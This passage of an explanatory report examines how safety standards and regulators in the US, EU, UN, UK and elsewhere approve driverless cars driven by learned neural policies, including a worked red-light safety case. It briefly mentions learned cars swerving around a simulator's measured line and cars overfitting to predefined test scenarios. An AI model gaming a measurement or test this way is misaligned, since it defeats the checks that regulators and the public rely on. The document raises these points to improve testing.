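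A learned policy fits this scheme badly. When the network in the crossing example holds its speed past a motionless child, nothing has malfunctioned, because the network computes what its weights specify. A driverless car also has no driver to keep control. Ghalan and colleagues credit Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner with describing in 2016 how ISO 26262 conflicts with autonomous driving. In 2017, Rick Salay and colleagues pointed out that a training set is always an incomplete specification. They also noted that the standard assumes software is made of components, each with its own requirements, which an end-to-end network doesn't have.

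ISO 21448 deals with hazards that remain when nothing is broken, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the known hazards by redesigning the system or narrowing the conditions in which it may drive, and they search for unknown ones. The motionless child is this kind of hazard, and KataGo's blindness to rings of stones would be too. The standard addresses the right problem, but engineers can't tell from it when they have searched enough. Retraining can also make a previously safe situation hazardous.

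ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies these ideas to AI components. It covers how developers choose and document training data, set safety requirements for a trained model, test it and monitor it after release. A United Nations group on AI in vehicles is drafting a similar reference document, which lists data as a "safety-relevant engineering artefact", according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the simulator and the reward function are the equivalent of the data set, so a developer would have to document them just as carefully, including details such as the position of a line across a lane in the simulator, which was the important fact in the Tartu experiment.

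UL 4600, an American standard, covers the whole autonomous product and is built around the safety case. It lists topics that the safety case has to address and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular tests.

Ghalan and colleagues argue that all four standards assume a system can be broken down into lists of failures and hazards, which is hardest to do for the end-to-end policies that perform best. This probably affects UL 4600 least, because a company can base its safety case on measured performance without explaining the weights. But a well-organised safety case can then rest on weak evidence, and only a skilled assessor will notice.

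### Who decides

The table compares four legal routes as they stand in December 2026.

| Route | Who decides | Main evidence | Is the learned model examined? | What a software update triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The manufacturer | Its own certification that the vehicle meets federal standards | No | No approval, but a recall if it corrects a safety defect |
| California | State agencies, by permit | The company's application and test record | Its driving is, its weights are not | New approval if the cars are to drive in new conditions |
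| EU | A national approval authority | Safety argument, audit and witnessed tests | Through documents and driving tests | New software identification if the change affects approved functions |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | A national approval authority | Safety management, safety case and monitoring | Through the safety case | Thresholds still under discussion |

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without government approval before sale. The federal standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but none tests how well software drives. NHTSA can act once a defect appears, as it did with Waymo's school bus fault. Its guidance on automated driving is voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency is collecting comments on an update to that guidance from July 2026 to July 2027, and that the update may include chapters on safety cases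 and work zones.

In California, a company also needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to sell rides in them. These permits let the state restrict a fleet much faster than a federal investigation would, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

The United Nations has written two sets of rules because countries approve cars in different ways. One is a global technical regulation, meant to work in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN delegates adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026). The regulation has no direct force, so each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains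 this process and adds that a country which finds it can't do so must explain why in writing.

The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

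Both texts depend on a safety case, which an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The manufacturer also needs an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life, and its virtual tests must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A Japanese delegate who helped lead the drafting said that the rules rely more on these elements and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). In September, the UK submitted a list of requirements in Regulation 185 that have no stated method of assessment.

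Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The standard is that of a careful and competent human driver. A named company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives and must ensure that it continues to meet the requirements for authorisation, including after updates. According to ITF, that company may be the manufacturer, a software designer or a joint venture. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so the detailed evidence requirements are still to come.

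China led the drafting of the global regulation's core content, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). China's industry ministry is now writing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements. They will cover Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over, and Level 4 cars, which need no human within their operational design domain (the roads, weather and speeds they are designed for).

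### What a European examiner sees

The EU's rules are the most detailed of these already in force, so they best show how an examiner deals with a learned driver. The manufacturer describes the system, analyses its hazards and explains how it tested the result. The authority then spot-checks whether the argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the manufacturer did what it describes. The authority also chooses tests to run or witness on a track and on the road. Simulation can support an approval but can't be its only basis.

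Some of the required documents suit hand-written software better than learned networks. For example, the manufacturer must list every input and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour. An engineer can explain how the distance to the car ahead affects braking, but nobody can explain what each of the hundreds of thousands of numbers in a camera image does. The manufacturer would presumably list "camera image" as a single input, which would satisfy the rule but explain little. The required documents don't include the network's weights or the reward function. If the system keeps learning after approval, the manufacturer must document how it processes data, but this requirement doesn't apply to a network whose weights stay fixed between releases.

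The driving tests must also confirm that the car "does not show unpredictable behaviour", a term missing from the 35 defined in the regulation's main list. An examiner who looks for erratic driving would pass a network that drives past every motionless child at full speed, because it does the same thing every time. An examiner who asks whether an ordinary pedestrian could anticipate the car's behaviour would fail it, but only if they thought to test it with a motionless child.

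The EU compares the car's risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in similar service, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be strong evidence that its cars meet the overall criterion, but it wouldn't show that they handle freeway closures as well as people do.

The regulation suggests an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, or 0.4 per 100 million, compared with 1.10 on American roads. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target would take about 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. That is almost three times Waymo's total driverless mileage. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them, and in practice they have to, because no company could drive that far before its first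 approval.

The EU also limits the damage a mistaken approval can do. Its scheme covers automated parking and vehicles that operate in predefined areas or on predefined routes, and it allows at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited registrations possible, but only for automated valet parking, where the car may not exceed 30 km/h.

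### A safety case for red lights

Even a simple-sounding rule such as "does not pass red lights" needs an exact meaning before anyone can build a safety case for it. The two simulators in the Tartu experiment, for example, counted red-light violations differently. A police officer may wave a car through a red light, and many American junctions allow a right turn on red. A workable claim might be that the car crosses the stop line against a red signal for its lane, without legal permission, at most once per 100,000 red lights.

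The argument then has to show that the car recognises the signal that applies to it, that it plans to stop, that the brakes can stop it as planned, and that all this remains true after updates.

Mathematical proof is most useful for the planning and braking. Let v be the car's speed, ρ its response time, b its braking rate and t the length of the yellow light. The car needs a distance of vρ + v²/2b to stop, and at a steady speed it covers vt before the light turns red. If the stopping distance is longer, there is a stretch of road from which the car can neither stop in time nor reach the line before red. Such a stretch doesn't exist as long as

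v ≤ 2b(t − ρ).

With a 3-second yellow, a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 3 metres per second squared, 15 metres per second (54 km/h) is the highest speed at which a car can always either stop at the light or reach it before it turns red without speeding up. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, that limit falls to 10 metres per second. At 14 metres per second, the car would need 56 metres to stop on the wet road but would cover only 42 during the yellow. If it is 50 metres away when the light turns yellow, it will run the red unless it speeds up. The safety case therefore has to include slowing down on wet roads before the light changes, a requirement that tests on dry roads would not reveal.

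This proof covers every speed and distance, but it assumes that the colour of the light, the length of the yellow and the grip of the road are known. Engineers can't prove that the network recognises a red light, because a red light in a camera image is as hard to define exactly as a pedestrian.

Road driving can supply evidence about whether a car recognises red lights, because red lights are far more common than deaths. By the rule of three, 300,000 red lights without a violation support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the car runs fewer than 1 in 100,000. A fleet that meets 50,000 red lights a day would need six days. But human reviewers or the city's signal records would have to confirm independently that each light was red. If the company relies on the car's own perception, any red light the car misreads as green will be logged as green, and the violation will not be counted.

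A good average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose that at one signal in 1,000, the cars can't read the light when the sun is low behind it, so every car that meets a red light there at that time drives through it. If 1% of the red lights the cars meet at these signals fall at that time, the overall rate is one violation per 100,000 red lights, and the claim still holds.

Simulation can help find such cases by varying the sun, hiding signals behind lorries and adding temporary lights at roadworks. The test must not reuse the measurement that the car was trained on. In the Tartu simulator, a test that counted only line crossings would have missed every car that swerved around the line, but checking whether the car enters the junction by any route would catch them.

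A run-time checker with its own signal detector can reject a path through the junction whenever it detects a red light. This protects against a planner that has learned to run red lights, and against some recognition errors. It doesn't help if low sun causes both the checker's detector and the planner's to fail, and it needs an exception for when an officer waves the car through.

The approval authority adds its own tests. The EU requires at least one set at signals or an officer's stop instruction. The car goes straight, turns left and turns right, doing each once with no vehicle ahead, once behind a car and once behind a motorcycle, which makes nine tests. If these were a random sample, nine tests without a violation would show with 95% confidence only that the car runs fewer than about 28% of red lights (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). The authority can ask for more tests. The tests are meant to confirm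 the manufacturer's argument rather than replace it.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The car can always stop if it knows the signal and the road's grip | Whether it knows them |
| Road driving | The average violation rate of the current release | Rare conditions and later releases |
| Simulation | Behaviour in unusual situations that engineers have modelled | Situations nobody has modelled |
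| Run-time checker | Protection when the planner proposes a bad path | Errors that both detectors share |
| Witnessed tests | The car behaves as the documents describe in a few cases | Almost everything between those cases |

Together, these make a much better case than any one alone. The main gap is recognition in conditions that nobody thought to simulate and that the fleet has rarely met. ISO 21448 calls this an unknown hazard, and more proofs about braking won't remove it. The company can still limit the consequences by watching for violations after release. At the claimed rate, the fleet in this example would run one red light every two days on average. At that rate, it would run five or more in a day only about once in 16 years, so five in a day would be strong evidence that the safety case had failed.

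### When the software changes

An approval applies to particular software, but a learned driver may get new weights every few weeks. The EU tracks these changes with an identification number for the software relevant to the approval. If a new version changes a function the regulation covers, the number must change. The car also records which version was running whenever it has a collision or makes an emergency manoeuvre. The manufacturer's safety management certificate lasts at most three years, after which the manufacturer needs another audit.

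This system is hard to apply to a retrained network because someone has to judge which functions an update affects, and retraining may affect all of them. An engineer could easily have reported the Waymo update behind the school bus violations as an improvement in prediction that did not affect how the car behaves around school buses.

The UN groups have not decided which updates should require a new approval. System updates and end-to-end AI are both on the agenda for the second phase of their work, which is due to produce draft rules by January 2029. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" in October 2026. Authorities would audit how a company handles data, training, testing and changes, so they would not need to re-approve each model update.

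The proposal would avoid delaying software corrections, which can reach a whole fleet within days. A full re-approval could have left Waymo's faulty version on the road for months. But an audit shows only that a company follows a sensible process, and such a company can still release a bad network. A fixed set of tests that every release must pass, combined with a gradual rollout and an alarm like the one for red lights, would catch some of these faults without requiring a new approval for each release. This would work best for faults that occur often enough to be counted.

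Japan has asked whether end-to-end systems need rules of their own. In its October proposal, it says it is hard to see how these systems decide, reproduce their behaviour, or find the cause of an accident. Japan wants the UN group to identify the issues and discuss whether they call for specific requirements before amending the text. The UN therefore adopted its current rules before the countries behind them had agreed on how to treat end-to-end systems, which many companies now build.

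### Why not give the car a driving test?

Britain's practical driving test lasts about 40 minutes, and the examiner cannot read a candidate's neurons any better than an engineer can read a network's weights. If this short test is enough to license a teenager, it seems unfair to require proofs, simulations and millions of miles of driving before approving a self-driving car.

A driving test works for people because the examiner knows a lot about them. A 17-year-old who stops for an adult at a crossing will almost certainly stop for a child in a costume, even though the test includes no such child. The examiner can infer this because the candidate has spent years of ordinary life learning what children are. The same inference fails for neural networks. KataGo would have passed any test of its playing strength even though it misjudged rings of stones. ITF notes that AI systems make decisions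 in fundamentally different ways from people, and concludes that the separate rules for licensing drivers and approving vehicles don't suit a vehicle that is also the driver.

Copying also means that one mistaken approval affects every car in the fleet. If one in 100 people who pass a driving test is unsafe, a group of 4,488 human drivers, the size of the fleet in Waymo's November recall, contains about 45 unsafe ones. If one in 100 approved networks is unsafe, a fleet of that size running a single network has either no unsafe cars or 4,488, although the average is still about 45.

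Copying the same driving software to every car also makes thorough testing affordable, because the company can spread the cost across its fleet. No country could spend a million dollars examining each new human driver. A 10-million-dollar examination of the software would add about 2,200 dollars per car for a fleet of 4,488, and less for a larger fleet, although the company would have to repeat part of the examination for each software release.

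The argument from personal liability is weaker. Human drivers risk injury, prosecution and the loss of their licence, and fear of these presumably makes them more careful in ways no test measures. A network faces no such risks, but its manufacturer can be penalised. The EU holds the manufacturer responsible for safety throughout the system's life, even after an authority has accepted the evidence, and the UK assigns responsibility to a named company. Whether this works as well as personal liability depends on how large the penalties are and how reliably investigators can trace a crash to its cause. One of Japan's concerns about end-to-end systems is that this tracing may be difficult.

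Still, we license people without being able to explain how their brains produce their driving, so it would be unreasonable to forbid a car only because nobody can explain its weights. Regulators have largely taken this view, and none of the approval systems in the table requires an explanation of individual weights. The differences between people and networks do, however, justify a much longer and more varied test than the one human drivers take.

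### Judging behaviour or judging outcomes

Regulators can specify how a car should drive or limit how many people it hurts, and the EU's rules do both. Some requirements describe behaviour exactly. For example, if a vehicle that was visible beforehand cuts in with a closing speed of 60 km/h, a car with belted passengers must avoid a collision when impact would otherwise be at least 1.64 seconds away. The rules also set an outcome target of one death per 10 million hours, which leaves the manufacturer to decide how the car should drive.

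An examiner can check behaviour before anyone gets hurt, and a violation counts even if it causes no crash. This matters for failures like passing a stopped school bus, which barely show up in crash statistics. But rules about behaviour are never complete, and companies may tune their cars to the tests. The ITF warns that predefined scenarios can lead to overfitting, where a car does well on the known scenarios but worse on others. It recommends updating and randomising the scenarios.

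Passengers and pedestrians care about outcomes, and measuring them doesn't depend on anyone's list of scenarios. But deaths are so rare that it takes a long time to gather enough evidence. A total can also hide who bears the risk. If human drivers in a city would kill eight car occupants and two pedestrians, and a driverless fleet kills two occupants and three pedestrians, the fleet halves the number of deaths but is more dangerous for people on foot. The EU's rules address part of this problem by forbidding the system to put the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside it.

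The UN's standard requires a car to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). This could refer to behaviour, meaning that the car should do what such a driver would do in each situation, or to outcomes, meaning that it should crash no more often than such a driver. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers may combine approaches, none of which is presumed better, as long as they explain how they apply the standard.

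Applying the outcome version requires knowing how often a competent and careful driver crashes, which nobody has measured well. Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver, who crashes more often than a competent and careful one. If careful drivers have half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction against the average driver becomes a 64% reduction against a careful one, because 18% of the average rate is 36% of the careful rate. Waymo would still pass comfortably, but a fleet only 40% better than average would fail, because its rate would be 60% of the average and a careful driver's would be 50%.

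Regulators are also looking for warning signs that are common enough to count and closely linked to crashes. The European Commission tested two such measures on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of ordinary drivers. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These results are useful for human driving, but the distance to the car ahead may give no warning when a network drives smoothly towards a pedestrian it hasn't recognised.
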